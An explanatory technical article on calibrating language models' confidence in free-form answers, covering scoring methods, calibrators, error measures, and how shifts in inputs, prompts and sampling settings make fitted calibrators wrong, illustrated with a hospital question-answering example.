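# Confidence calibration of open-ended text generation when deployment inputs differ from the calibration set

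## How a generated answer gets a probability of being correct

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, picking each from a probability distribution over all possible next tokens. It will answer almost any question, and its wrong answers tend to read as smoothly as its right ones. Confidence calibration aims to give each answer a reliable probability of being correct, so that about 80% of the answers marked 80% are correct. In open-ended generation, the model writes its answer freely and many different texts can be correct, which makes it harder to measure the model's confidence and to judge whether an answer is right. The standard tool is a calibrator, a function fitted on answers of known correctness and then applied to new ones. It works when the new questions resemble the ones used for fitting, but in deployment they often don't.

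### One question from prompt to decision

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses the example question "What is the target of Sotorasib?" Sotorasib is a cancer drug that targets a mutated protein, KRAS G12C. Given the same instructions, a model sometimes gives that answer and sometimes gives G12D, a different mutation.

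Suppose a hospital runs such a model for its staff, and this time the model generates the answer that the target is KRAS G12D. The prompt and the answer together are the input, X. Some procedure computes a confidence score, S, which is meant to rise with the answer's chance of being correct. Here the software prompts the model for its confidence, and the model outputs 85%, so S = 0.85. A calibrator, g, turns 0.85 into a probability that the answer is correct, perhaps 0.25. The software compares that probability with a threshold to decide whether to show the answer, withhold it, or pass the question to a pharmacist.

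Before launch, the hospital collects a calibration set to fit the calibrator g. It contains a few hundred earlier questions, the model's answers with their scores, and a label Y for each answer, which is 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if not. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual ways to assign these labels: an exact match with a reference answer, a test of whether the two texts mean the same, or a second language model acting as judge. There are normally no labels after launch, so g is based only on the earlier answers.

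The standard calibration measures use only a score and a label for each answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that these measures are the same for classifiers and text generators, and that the difficulty with free text is defining the score and the label.

### Where the score comes from

*Confidence over Time* (2026) sorts confidence scores into four families, according to whether they come from token probabilities, the model's own statements, agreement among several answers, or the network's internal states.

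The cheapest score reuses the probabilities that the model computed while writing. For a prompt q and an answer with tokens a₁ to aₙ, the length-normalised token probability is

$$S=\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{n} p(a_t \mid q, a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})\Big)^{1/n}.$$

Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 have a product of 0.648 and a normalised score of 0.865, the cube root of that product. Without the root, a long answer would score low just because of its length. The score measures how probable the wording was, which can differ a good deal from how likely the answer is to be correct. For instance, Ma and colleagues note that the final figure in mathematical reasoning can be highly probable given the steps before it even when those steps are wrong.

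Another way is to show the model its own answer and ask whether it is true. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced the resulting score, P(True), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. It is usually the probability of the token "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False".

The hospital uses stated (or verbalised) confidence, in which the model writes a number for how confident it is. This method needs access only to text. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues found that for the chat models of the time, including GPT-4, stated numbers were typically better calibrated than token probabilities, often with half the calibration error. Stated numbers can still be poorly calibrated, though, and the same number can correspond to different accuracy in different models. On a chart-reading quiz in Sánchez's *Clean Scores, Buried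 Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini-3.1-Pro stated average confidences of 97.9 and 97.8 out of 100, but GPT-5.6-sol was right 97.1% of the time and Gemini-3.1-Pro only 84.3%. Models can also state too little confidence, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on all four types of multiple-choice question in *ConfidenceBench* (2026).

Scores based on agreement require several answers to the same prompt. If the model answers the sotorasib question ten times and gives G12C seven times and G12D three times, the self-consistency of the G12D answer is 0.3, although the model stated 85% for it. Counting agreement is easy when answers are single letters and awkward when they are sentences. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, dealt with this by sampling answers, grouping those that imply each other, adding up the probability p(c) of each group c, and computing the entropy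 over groups:

$$SE=-\sum_c p(c)\,\log p(c).$$

In their small example, a model must name the capital of France. If it gives "Paris", "Rome" and "London" probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.94. If the 0.4 belongs to "It's Paris" instead, the first two answers merge into one group with probability 0.9, and the semantic entropy drops to 0.33, while an entropy over wordings stays at 0.94. High entropy means low confidence, so a decreasing function converts it to a confidence score. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) describes one that equals 1 at zero entropy and decays towards 0. Semantic entropy is a property of the question rather than of a particular answer. If seven sampled answers are G12C and three are G12D, it is about 0.61 whichever of the two the user sees. No measure of agreement can detect an error that the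 model makes every time, as Farquhar and colleagues state.

The remaining family of methods trains a small classifier, called a probe, on the network's hidden states, the vectors of numbers it computes on the way to its output. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the common linear form, S = σ(w·h + b), where h is the hidden state, σ(z) = 1/(1+e⁻ᶻ) maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training on labelled answers sets w and b. Kadavath and colleagues had earlier trained a similar classifier to predict, from the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly. On four factual question sets and two model families, *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found a linear probe far better calibrated than the model's stated confidence. A probe needs access to the network's internals and a labelled training set, so it depends on old data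 even before a calibrator is added.

### Calibration and the standard calibrators

A calibrator g is perfectly calibrated if, for every probability p that it reports,

$$P(Y=1 \mid g(S)=p)=p.$$

Calibration describes groups of answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the example of a model that always reports a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

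Three calibrators account for most of the practice. Two of them work on the log-odds of the score, logit(s) = log(s/(1−s)). Temperature scaling has one parameter, T > 0:

$$g(s)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{logit}(s)}{T}\right).$$

A T above 1 pulls every score towards one half, and a T below 1 pushes it away. Platt scaling has a slope a and a shift b:

$$g(s)=\sigma\big(a\,\text{logit}(s)+b\big).$$

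With b = 0 it reduces to temperature scaling. The usual way to fit either is to choose the parameters that make the labels of the calibration set most probable. Isotonic regression assumes no particular curve. Among all functions that never decrease, it picks the one that minimises

$$\sum_i \big(g(s_i)-y_i\big)^2.$$

The algorithm sorts the answers by score and, wherever a higher score goes with lower accuracy, merges the neighbouring answers and gives them their average accuracy. The probability therefore rises in steps as the score increases.

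Without the shift b, temperature scaling cannot move a score across one half, so if a model states more than 50% on every question and is right on fewer than half of them, no T will calibrate it. Shen (2026) proves this in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* and finds that eight of 22 combinations of small model and multiple-choice task ended up at the theoretical floor. For Gemma3-1B, which answered 25.5% of a set of school science questions correctly, temperature scaling cut the expected calibration error (defined below) from 0.687 to 0.262, and Platt scaling cut it to 0.030.

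*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), which made temperature scaling popular, found that this one-parameter method beat more flexible ones on most image classifiers. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) found temperature scaling generally ineffective on language models that revise code, where Platt scaling and isotonic regression did about equally well. These results seem to conflict, but part of the difference is probably due to how many numbers are being scaled. An image classifier has one number per class, so a high temperature can lower the top class's probability to about 1/K for K classes, whereas it can lower a single correctness score only to about one half.

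Isotonic regression loses some distinctions between confidence levels because it merges neighbouring ones. In Shen's experiments, it reduced the number of distinct levels from an average of 20.2 to 5.3. But it can also greatly reduce calibration error. Ma and colleagues applied it to the averaged answer-token probabilities of Llama-3.1-8B on a hard arithmetic set and reduced the error from 0.622 to 0.064, using calibration and test questions from the same set.

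### Ten answers, worked through

Suppose the hospital's calibration set had only ten answers, with three different stated confidences among them.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 0.85 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) puts answers of similar confidence into M groups, or bins, and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its share of the N answers:

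$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}_m-\text{conf}_m\big|.$$

Here it is 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.47. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each probability and its outcome,

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2,$$

and comes to 0.42. Writing 0.5 next to every answer would have scored 0.25, so as probabilities the stated numbers are worse than useless.

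The scores rank the answers quite well. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table has 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The correct answer scores higher in 20 of them, including the half-counts for ties, so the AUROC is 0.83.

Isotonic regression replaces the three stated values with the three accuracies. On these ten answers, the ECE falls to 0, the Brier score falls to 0.15, and the AUROC stays at 0.83. The ECE of 0 is too optimistic because the method was fitted and scored on the same answers. It gives answers stated at 0.75 no chance of being correct, but two wrong answers are too few to justify that. A Platt curve with a = 1.82 and b = −4.25 does nearly as well, mapping the three levels to about 0.75, 0.25 and 0.10.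 Shen proves that a strictly increasing calibrator leaves the AUROC unchanged, so it can change the probabilities but not how well they separate correct answers from incorrect ones. For Gemma3-1B above, the AUROC was 0.516, so the excellent ECE of 0.030 reflects little more than reporting the model's average accuracy on every question.

The same split between ranking and calibration appears on open research problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and state a probability for each before trying. On the 87 that survived an audit, the mean stated probability was 0.617 and the success rate was 0.103. The ECE was 0.513 and the Brier score was 0.351, again worse than always writing 0.5. Yet the AUROC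 was 0.714, and the model settled problems it had rated at 0.75 or more at over three times the rate of the rest (4 of 17 against 5 of 70). The overconfidence is well supported, but the ranking result is shaky because it rests on only nine successes.

ECE depends on how answers are binned, and papers bin them differently. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers, Guo and colleagues use fifteen bins of equal width, and Khaitan and colleagues use five bins above 0.5. A method can also get a low ECE by assigning every answer the overall accuracy as its probability. In the ten-answer example, assigning 0.4 to every answer gives an ECE of 0, an AUROC of 0.5 and a Brier score of 0.24. The Brier score differs between this and the isotonic result because it depends on both ranking and calibration.

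### What the probability decides

Some decisions need only the ranking. If the hospital has enough pharmacists to check a fifth of all answers, it can sort the answers by raw score and send them the lowest fifth. The hospital needs actual probabilities to promise an error rate or to weigh costs. If a wrong answer costs ten times as much as a pharmacist's time, showing an answer with probability p of being correct has an expected cost of 10(1−p), against 1 for sending it to a pharmacist. The software should therefore show the answer only when p exceeds 0.9. This rule depends on p being accurate. Using the raw scores in the table, the software would show four answers, one of them wrong, and after calibration it would show none.

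Shen reports an example from a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, in which the system answered or deferred to a person based on a confidence threshold of 0.702. On one question, Qwen2.5-14B gave a confidence of 100%. The calibrator lowered this to 0.94, and the system answered correctly. On a legal question about domestic violence, the model gave a wrong answer with 90% confidence, but the calibrator lowered this to 0.696 and the system deferred to a person.

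### The assumption behind the fit

These methods carry over to new questions only if deployment data resemble the calibration set. Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that training, validation and test data come from the same distribution. Shen derives a guarantee on the error rate of the answers shown, but says it no longer holds if the distribution changes. Basic conformal prediction, which returns a set of answers with a guaranteed success rate, relies on a similar assumption.

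P is the distribution of the calibration set, and Q is the distribution in deployment. They can differ in several ways, which call for different remedies.

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes between calibration (P) and deployment (Q), so Q(X) ≠ P(X), but the chance of correctness for each input stays the same, so Q(Y|X) = P(Y|X). For example, if a hospital opens a cancer ward, questions about cancer drugs might go from one in twenty to one in three, while any particular answer is as likely to be right as before.

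Under conditional shift, the probability that the same answer to the same question is correct changes, so Q(Y|X) ≠ P(Y|X). For example, a model that correctly names the prime minister before an election will be wrong if it gives the same answer after someone else takes office.

Under label shift, the share of correct answers differs between the calibration set and deployment, Q(Y) ≠ P(Y), but the distribution of inputs among correct answers and among incorrect answers stays the same, Q(X|Y) = P(X|Y). For example, a help desk that builds its calibration set largely from customer complaints will overrepresent wrong answers. This is label shift if the complaints are a representative sample of the wrong answers and the other examples are a representative sample of the correct ones.

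Covariate shift can make a calibrator's probabilities badly wrong even though it changes nothing about any single answer. The calibrator's only input is the score, and answers with the same score can differ in reliability, so a new mix of inputs can change how often answers with that score are correct.

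## Why a fitted calibrator becomes wrong when the mix of inputs changes

Suppose a model answers easy and hard questions, and gives a confidence score of 0.8 to the same share of its answers to each. At that score, 90% of answers to easy questions are correct, compared with 50% of answers to hard ones. Easy questions make up three quarters of the calibration set but only one quarter of the questions in deployment. The table breaks down 1,000 answers with a score of 0.8 in each setting.

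| | Easy answers | Of these, correct | Hard answers | Of these, correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration set | 750 | 675 | 250 | 125 | 80% |
| Deployment | 250 | 225 | 750 | 375 | 60% |

On the calibration set, answers with a score of 0.8 are correct 80% of the time, so a good calibrator will output 80%. In deployment, that estimate is 20 points too high because a larger share of the answers are hard, even though easy answers are still right 90% of the time and hard ones 50%. Collecting more labels from the old mix would only make the 80% estimate more precise.

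The error matters when a decision depends on the probability. If a wrong answer costs four times as much as a pharmacist's check, showing an answer unchecked is cheaper on average than checking it only when its probability of being correct exceeds 0.75. The calibrator gives these answers a probability of 0.8, so the hospital's software would show them, at an apparent average cost of 0.8 checks each. Their actual probability of being correct is 0.6, which makes the real average cost 1.6 checks each, so it would be cheaper to send them all to a pharmacist.

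Any mix of the two kinds of question has an accuracy between 50% and 90%, so at this score the calibrator can be at most 30 percentage points too high or 10 too low. It has to give both kinds the same number because it receives only the score, whereas a calibrator that also received the kind of question could report 0.9 for one and 0.5 for the other and stay correct under every mix.

### The general formula

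Let r(x) = P(Y=1 | X=x) be the chance that the answer in input x is correct. Covariate shift leaves r alone and changes only how often each x occurs. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) describes calibration after training as a job in two parts: the scores sort the inputs into groups, and the labels give an estimate of the share of correct answers in each group. With plenty of data and a flexible enough curve, the calibrator's output at score s approaches

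$$E_P[Y\mid S=s]=E_P[r(X)\mid S=s].$$

This is an average of r over all inputs that receive the score s, each counted as often as it occurs in the calibration set. The correct value in deployment is the same average under Q, which Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, take as their target. To connect the two, let w(x) = Q(x)/P(x) be the density ratio, which is how much more common an input is in deployment than in the calibration set. Then

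$$E_Q[Y\mid S=s]=\frac{\sum_{x:\,S(x)=s} r(x)\,Q(x)}{\sum_{x:\,S(x)=s} Q(x)}=\frac{\sum_{x:\,S(x)=s} r(x)\,w(x)\,P(x)}{\sum_{x:\,S(x)=s} w(x)\,P(x)}=\frac{E_P[w(X)\,Y\mid S=s]}{E_P[w(X)\mid S=s]}.$$

The first step relies on r being the same under P and Q. The second substitutes w(x)P(x) for Q(x). The third divides top and bottom by the probability of the score s under P, and puts Y in place of r(X), which has the same average for every input. (For continuous inputs, integrals replace the sums.)

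In the example, w is 1/3 for easy questions and 3 for hard ones. The numerator is 0.75 × 1/3 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.6 and the denominator is 0.75 × 1/3 + 0.25 × 3 = 1, which gives the 60% in the table.

Subtracting the calibrator's value from the correct one leaves

$$E_Q[Y\mid S=s]-E_P[Y\mid S=s]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_P\big(w(X),\,r(X)\mid S=s\big)}{E_P[w(X)\mid S=s]}.$$

If, among inputs with the same score, the less reliable ones become more common in deployment, the covariance is negative and the calibrator's estimate is too high. The covariance is positive and the estimate too low if the more reliable ones become more common. In the example, the covariance is −0.2.

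Besides covariate shift, the formula requires two conditions. Every kind of input in deployment must also occur in the calibration set (overlap), because w(x) is undefined where P(x) is zero. The score must also be a fixed function of X. Afrin and Shihab (2026) note in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, a study of language models as judges of other models' answers, that X must then include any random seed that affects the score. For self-consistency, X must include the extra sampled answers.

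The last expression in the derivation uses labels only from the calibration set, which is why reweighting that set can work. A later section covers reweighting.

### What a score leaves out

The grouping loss measures how much r varies among inputs that share a score. For the Brier score, it is the variance of r(X) at each score, averaged over scores. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a calibrated classifier that assigns a group of people a 60% risk of cancer, although one subgroup could have a risk of 100% and another 20%.

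The expected Brier score is the sum of a calibration loss, the grouping loss and an irreducible loss, which comes from the randomness that remains even when r is known. For the answers with a score of 0.8, these terms are 0, 0.03 and 0.13 on the calibration set, totaling 0.16. In deployment they are 0.04, 0.03 and 0.21, totaling 0.28. The new calibration loss of 0.04 is the square of the 20-point error. ECE on the calibration set would not have revealed this risk, since it reflects only the calibration loss, which was 0 there.

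Labels can reveal part of the problem in advance. Perez-Lebel and colleagues split the inputs that share a score into regions and compare the accuracy in each. If answers scored 0.7 are right 60% of the time in one region and 80% in another, the grouping loss at that score is above zero. The method gives only a lower bound on the grouping loss, because r may also vary within each region.

Language models have the same weakness. In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral-7B for the birth dates of 5,000 people and measured confidence in each answer by its agreement with other sampled answers. Overall, confidence matched accuracy well. When they split the people by nationality, calibration was satisfactory for Americans and French people but very poor for almost all Indians and Chinese people. If a service's users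 began to ask mostly about people from India or China, its confidence scores would become poorly calibrated, even if the model's answer about each person stayed just as reliable.

Chen and colleagues estimated a grouping loss of only 0.0021 for these birth dates, against a total Brier score of 0.114. That estimate is a lower bound, and even a small true grouping loss would not rule out large errors after the mix changes. The loss is an average over the old mix, so a rare group hardly affects it. If 1% of the answers with a given score come from a group whose accuracy is 40 points below the rest, that group adds only about 0.0016 to the grouping loss at that score. If deployment consisted entirely of that group, the calibrator would be almost 40 points too high there.

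### When a shift does no harm

If all inputs with the same score have the same chance of being answered correctly, the covariance is zero whatever the weights. The input then gives no information about correctness beyond the score, the grouping loss is zero, and a calibrator that is right on P stays right under every covariate shift with overlap.

A particular shift can be harmless under a weaker condition. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) prove in *Expectation Consistency Loss* that, under covariate shift, the correct probability for each score stays the same if and only if the average of r among inputs with that score is the same under P and Q. The input distribution can otherwise change in any way.

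In the illustration, the input is a single number x, centred on −0.5 in the calibration set and on +0.5 in deployment. The score and the chance of being correct both depend only on the distance from zero. For example, x = −1 and x = 1 both receive a score of 0.75 and are both right half the time, so moving weight from one to the other changes neither the scores nor the overall accuracy. The score also determines r completely, so the illustration satisfies the stronger condition too.

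Suppose new staff at the hospital ask more questions on which the model scores low, but the proportion of easy to hard questions at each score stays the same. This case satisfies only the weaker condition. Overall accuracy falls, and the average reported probability falls by the same amount. Questions with the same score still differ in difficulty, but the density ratio depends only on the score, so the covariance is zero. The next shift may well change the proportions, and the calibrator could then be wrong even though it performed well on this one.

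### Too few examples, or too stiff a curve

A calibrator can also fail when the score carries all the information. Write m(s) for the true accuracy at score s, which in this case is the same under P and Q. The expected squared error of a calibrator g on the calibration set's distribution is

$$E_P\big[(g(S)-Y)^2\big]=E_P\big[(g(S)-m(S))^2\big]+\text{constant}.$$

The fit weights each deviation from the true curve by how common that score is under the calibration distribution P, so a large deviation at a rare score adds little to the total error. If deployment produces mostly those scores, a calibrator with a small error on P can have a large error on the deployment distribution Q.

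A fitted calibrator can be wrong at some scores because it had too few labels there. If the true accuracy at a score is 80%, an estimate from 400 labelled answers has a standard error of 2 points, compared with 20 points for an estimate from four. A hospital whose calibration answers nearly all scored above 0.8 might have only a handful of labels between 0.3 and 0.5, but a harder mix of questions could put half of all answers in that range. *Distribution-free binary classification* proves an error bound for each bin that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of labels in it, so a bin with few labels has almost no guarantee.

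Isotonic regression has the same weakness. *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* (Rossellini, Barber and colleagues, 2026) proved the first bound on its ECE that holds for every distribution. With n calibration examples, the bound shrinks as n to the power −1/6, apart from a logarithmic factor, so halving it takes about 64 times as many labels. The bound applies to new answers only if they come from the same distribution as the calibration set. A badly estimated block of scores adds little to the ECE while those scores are rare, but they can become common in deployment and raise it.

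The fitted curve can also deviate from m(s) because neither temperature scaling nor Platt scaling can produce the right shape. More labels do not fix this, and the best available curve depends on where the calibration scores lie. In a related result, *Distribution-free binary classification* proves that no method that always produces a strictly increasing curve, as these two do, can guarantee calibration on every distribution, even with unlimited data.

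Afrin and Shihab built a test in which a change in the mix of inputs was certain to make the calibrator wrong. They took real confidence scores from twelve language-model judges and generated artificial labels that set accuracy at 75% below the median score and 25% above it. The calibration set contained mostly high scores, and the deployment set mostly low ones. Their version of Platt scaling cannot fit a decreasing curve, so it fitted an essentially flat line at the calibration set's average accuracy, which was far too low for deployment. Its Brier score on the deployment set was 0.324, worse than the 0.25 from always reporting 0.5.

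Weighting the calibration examples to resemble deployment reduced this to 0.256. The true curve would have scored 0.1875. Weighting moved the flat line to a better height but did not correct its shape, which caused most of the remaining error. The setup is deliberately unusual because accuracy falls as confidence rises. With a mild shift and accuracy curves estimated from the judges' real records, Platt scaling's inflexible curve fit well enough to do no harm, and the plain and weighted versions scored 0.232 and 0.231.

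More labels from the old mix fix errors caused by too little data, and a more flexible curve fixes errors caused by one that is too rigid, though it needs more labels. Neither helps when easy and hard questions get the same confidence score and their proportions change, because the calibrator's value for that score is right for the old mix P but wrong for the new mix Q.

### Why good ranking is no evidence of calibration

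An AUROC computed from a few deployment labels cannot show whether a strictly increasing calibrator still works, even if it is as high as before. Shen proved that such a calibrator leaves the AUROC unchanged. The AUROC depends only on the order of each pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, ties included, and the calibrator preserves that order. This is true on any distribution, so two strictly increasing calibrators always have the same AUROC on the same answers, however different their probabilities.

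Calibration can get worse while ranking improves, as the easy and hard questions show. Suppose half of the answers of each kind score 0.8, as before, and the other half score 0.3. Of the answers that score 0.3, 40% of the easy ones and none of the hard ones are correct. On the calibration mix, accuracy is 80% for answers that score 0.8 and 30% for those that score 0.3. The calibrator outputs exactly these values, and the AUROC is 0.75. In deployment, the accuracies fall to 60% and 10%, so every output probability is 20 points too high. The ECE rises from 0 to 0.2, while the AUROC rises to 0.77.

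The hospital could still send its lowest-scored answers to a pharmacist, and this selection would work slightly better than before, but its cost threshold would no longer work.

Isotonic regression can change the AUROC by creating ties. An almost flat Platt curve can also change it, and such curves are not rare with small calibration sets. In Afrin and Shihab's main experiment, which used 24 labelled answers per fit, 20.3% of the Platt fits had a slope below 0.01.

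### Early evidence from classifiers

Ma and colleagues, for example, found that calibrators for generated text transfer unequally between an easier and a harder arithmetic set. Researchers had already measured these failures on classifiers. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made the first large comparison in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. They fitted temperature scaling on ordinary validation data and tested it on increasingly distorted data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths. Temperature scaling reduced the median ECE from 0.127 to 0.049. For the worst quarter of the distorted sets, the ECE was still at least 0.180, compared with 0.288 without calibration.

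The old temperature was better than none on these photographs but worse than none on online advertisements, where the task was to predict clicks and Ovadia and colleagues randomly replaced some of the recorded features. There, temperature scaling raised the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113 and also worsened the Brier score. But randomly replaced features predict clicks less well than real ones, so this experiment includes some conditional shift and doesn't test a changed mix alone.

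Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, isolated the effect better by using artificial data with known true probabilities. They applied isotonic regression to a network that had not learned those probabilities well. Among inputs with a calibrated probability between 0.7 and 0.8, 70% to 80% were positive on the calibration distribution, but nearly 100% were positive on the shifted one. Isotonic regression is flexible, so the error is unlikely to come from a calibrator too rigid to fit the data. It probably arose because the inputs that received a given score differed between the two distributions.

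They then changed the ratio of two CIFAR-10 classes from 1:4 to 4:1. Platt scaling fitted on the old ratio had an ECE of 0.163, worse than the 0.134 without calibration. Fitting it on labels from the new ratio gave 0.037. With a smaller change, from 2:5 to 3:4, the calibrator fitted on the old ratio did no measurable harm (0.018, against 0.019 without calibration). *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) argues that a change in class proportions is better described as label shift, so these results are weaker evidence about covariate shift than the results on artificial data.

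Later methods have not eliminated the problem, even for images. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as new scanners, hospitals and locations. Recent calibrators designed for shift did not necessarily do much better than simple ones, and better calibration on shifted data often came with worse calibration on the original data. This trade-off is unavoidable in the easy and hard example, where a score of 0.8 would have to mean 80% in one place and 60% in the other.

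## What free-form answers add to the problem

An image classifier has no influence on the photographs it receives. In open-ended generation, part of the calibrator's input comes from the language model itself, because X contains both the prompt q and the answer a that the model wrote. How often an input occurs in the calibration set is therefore a product of two probabilities,

$$P(q,a)=P(q)\,\pi_P(a\mid q).$$

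Here π_P(a|q) is the chance that the model gives answer a to prompt q under the settings in use when the hospital collected its calibration set. If the model runs under other settings in deployment, with answer probabilities π_Q, the density ratio is

$$w(q,a)=\frac{Q(q)}{P(q)}\cdot\frac{\pi_Q(a\mid q)}{\pi_P(a\mid q)}.$$

When staff keep asking exactly the same questions, Q(q)/P(q) is 1 for every prompt, but the answers can still change.

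Sampling temperature, t, is a simple example. It raises each token's probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results to sum to 1 before the model picks a token. (It is separate from the T of temperature scaling, which the calibrator applies to a finished score.) Suppose that at t = 1 the model answers the sotorasib question with G12C 70% of the time and G12D 30% of the time. If the two answers differ in a single token, the share of G12C is 0.7²/(0.7² + 0.3²), or 84%, at t = 0.5 and 60% at t = 2. The model's accuracy on this question changes by 10 points or more, even though the prompt and the correct answer stay the same.

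The temperature can also change the score. If the software reads the token probabilities after applying the temperature, G12D scores 0.30 at t = 1 and 0.16 at t = 0.5. The formula from the previous section requires the score to be a fixed function of X, so it still holds if only the mix of answers changes but fails if the scores change too.

### What X has to contain

Whether a new temperature causes covariate shift depends on what X includes. The table describes a change from t = 1 to t = 0.5.

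| X contains | Does the chance of being correct change for a given X? | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|
| The score only | Usually, because a different mix of answers now gets each score | Conditional |
| The prompt only | Yes, from 70% to 84% for the sotorasib question | Conditional |
| The prompt and the answer | No, G12D is as wrong as before | Covariate |
| The prompt, the answer and the temperature | No, but t = 0.5 never occurs in the calibration set | Covariate, without overlap |

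If X includes both the prompt and the answer, reweighting the calibration set can work in principle, but two free-form answers are rarely the same text, so the calibration and deployment data overlap little. If the temperature also changes the scores, X must include it too, and then no calibration example resembles the deployment data.

The hospital can still keep its labels in that case, because whether a particular answer to a particular question is correct doesn't depend on the settings. It can recompute the scores of its old answers under the new settings and refit the calibrator. This corrects the scores, but the mix of answers still comes from the old settings.

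Adding more to X can turn other conditional shifts into covariate shifts. If X includes the date, the old prime minister's name is correct for dates before the election and wrong for dates after it, and that relationship never changes. But the calibration set then contains no inputs from after the election, so redefining X doesn't help fix the calibrator.

### The same answer with a different score

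The text before an answer affects the probability of every token in the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured this effect for five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets. They prompted each model for a short guess and a probability. They then kept the answers and their correctness labels fixed, and computed each answer's length-normalised token probability twice, once after that prompt and once after the bare question.

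The average score was 0.732 after the full prompt and 0.149 after the bare question. With the full prompt, the average score was above the model's accuracy in all 20 combinations of model and question set. With the bare question, it was below accuracy in 18 of them. A calibrator fitted in one context did not transfer to the other. AUROC was 0.757 with the full prompt and 0.568 with the bare question, so the prompt also changed how the scores ranked the answers, which no strictly increasing calibrator can correct.

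Adding an instruction to give only a short guess caused most of the difference, while moving the word "Answer:" from the user's turn to the model's turn had little effect. Kim and Kang did not vary the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before a conversation. Editing it could change the scores in the same way, since it also precedes the answer, but the size of that effect is unknown.

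Answer length also affects the confidence score, even when the chance that the answer is correct stays the same. Suppose a model answers with a single token to which it gives a probability of 0.5. The length-normalised score is 0.5. If a new prompt asks for full sentences, the same token might come with nine others that each have a probability of 0.99. The length-normalised score then rises to 0.92, while the score without normalisation falls slightly, to 0.46.

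Stated confidence also depends on how an answer is worded. Kim and Kang gave models correct answers to trivia questions in two accepted forms and asked for the probability that each was correct. Average confidence was 0.114 higher for the dataset's standard form than for the first listed alternative.

A model update can change the answers, their length and their token probabilities at once. Hu, Zhang and colleagues note in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) that training on human feedback often distorts token probabilities. An update to that stage of training could therefore make a calibrator inaccurate even if the model's factual knowledge stays the same.

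### Scores based on agreement

Self-consistency and semantic entropy depend on the sampling settings. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so repeated samples are identical and their agreement is 1 whether the answer is right or wrong. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) gives this as a reason agreement can be a poor measure of confidence. In *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), raising the temperature of Llama-2-13B from 0.2 to 1 improved every calibration measure, while the quality of its answers first rose and then fell.

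Agreement between samples also depends on how many answers are valid. Suppose a model is asked to name a drug that targets KRAS G12C, and it answers sotorasib in five of ten samples and adagrasib in the other five. Each answer has a self-consistency of 0.5, but both are correct. If the model splits its samples equally between G12C and G12D on the original question, self-consistency is also 0.5, but only half of the samples are correct. A calibrator fitted on questions like the original would output 0.5 in both cases, which is 50 percentage points too low for questions with two valid answers.

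*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* found that models' accuracy rose with the number of correct answers while their estimated confidence fell. On a mix of questions with different numbers of correct answers, nearly all existing calibration methods failed. The paper proposes adding up the probabilities of several high-confidence answers instead of using only the top one.

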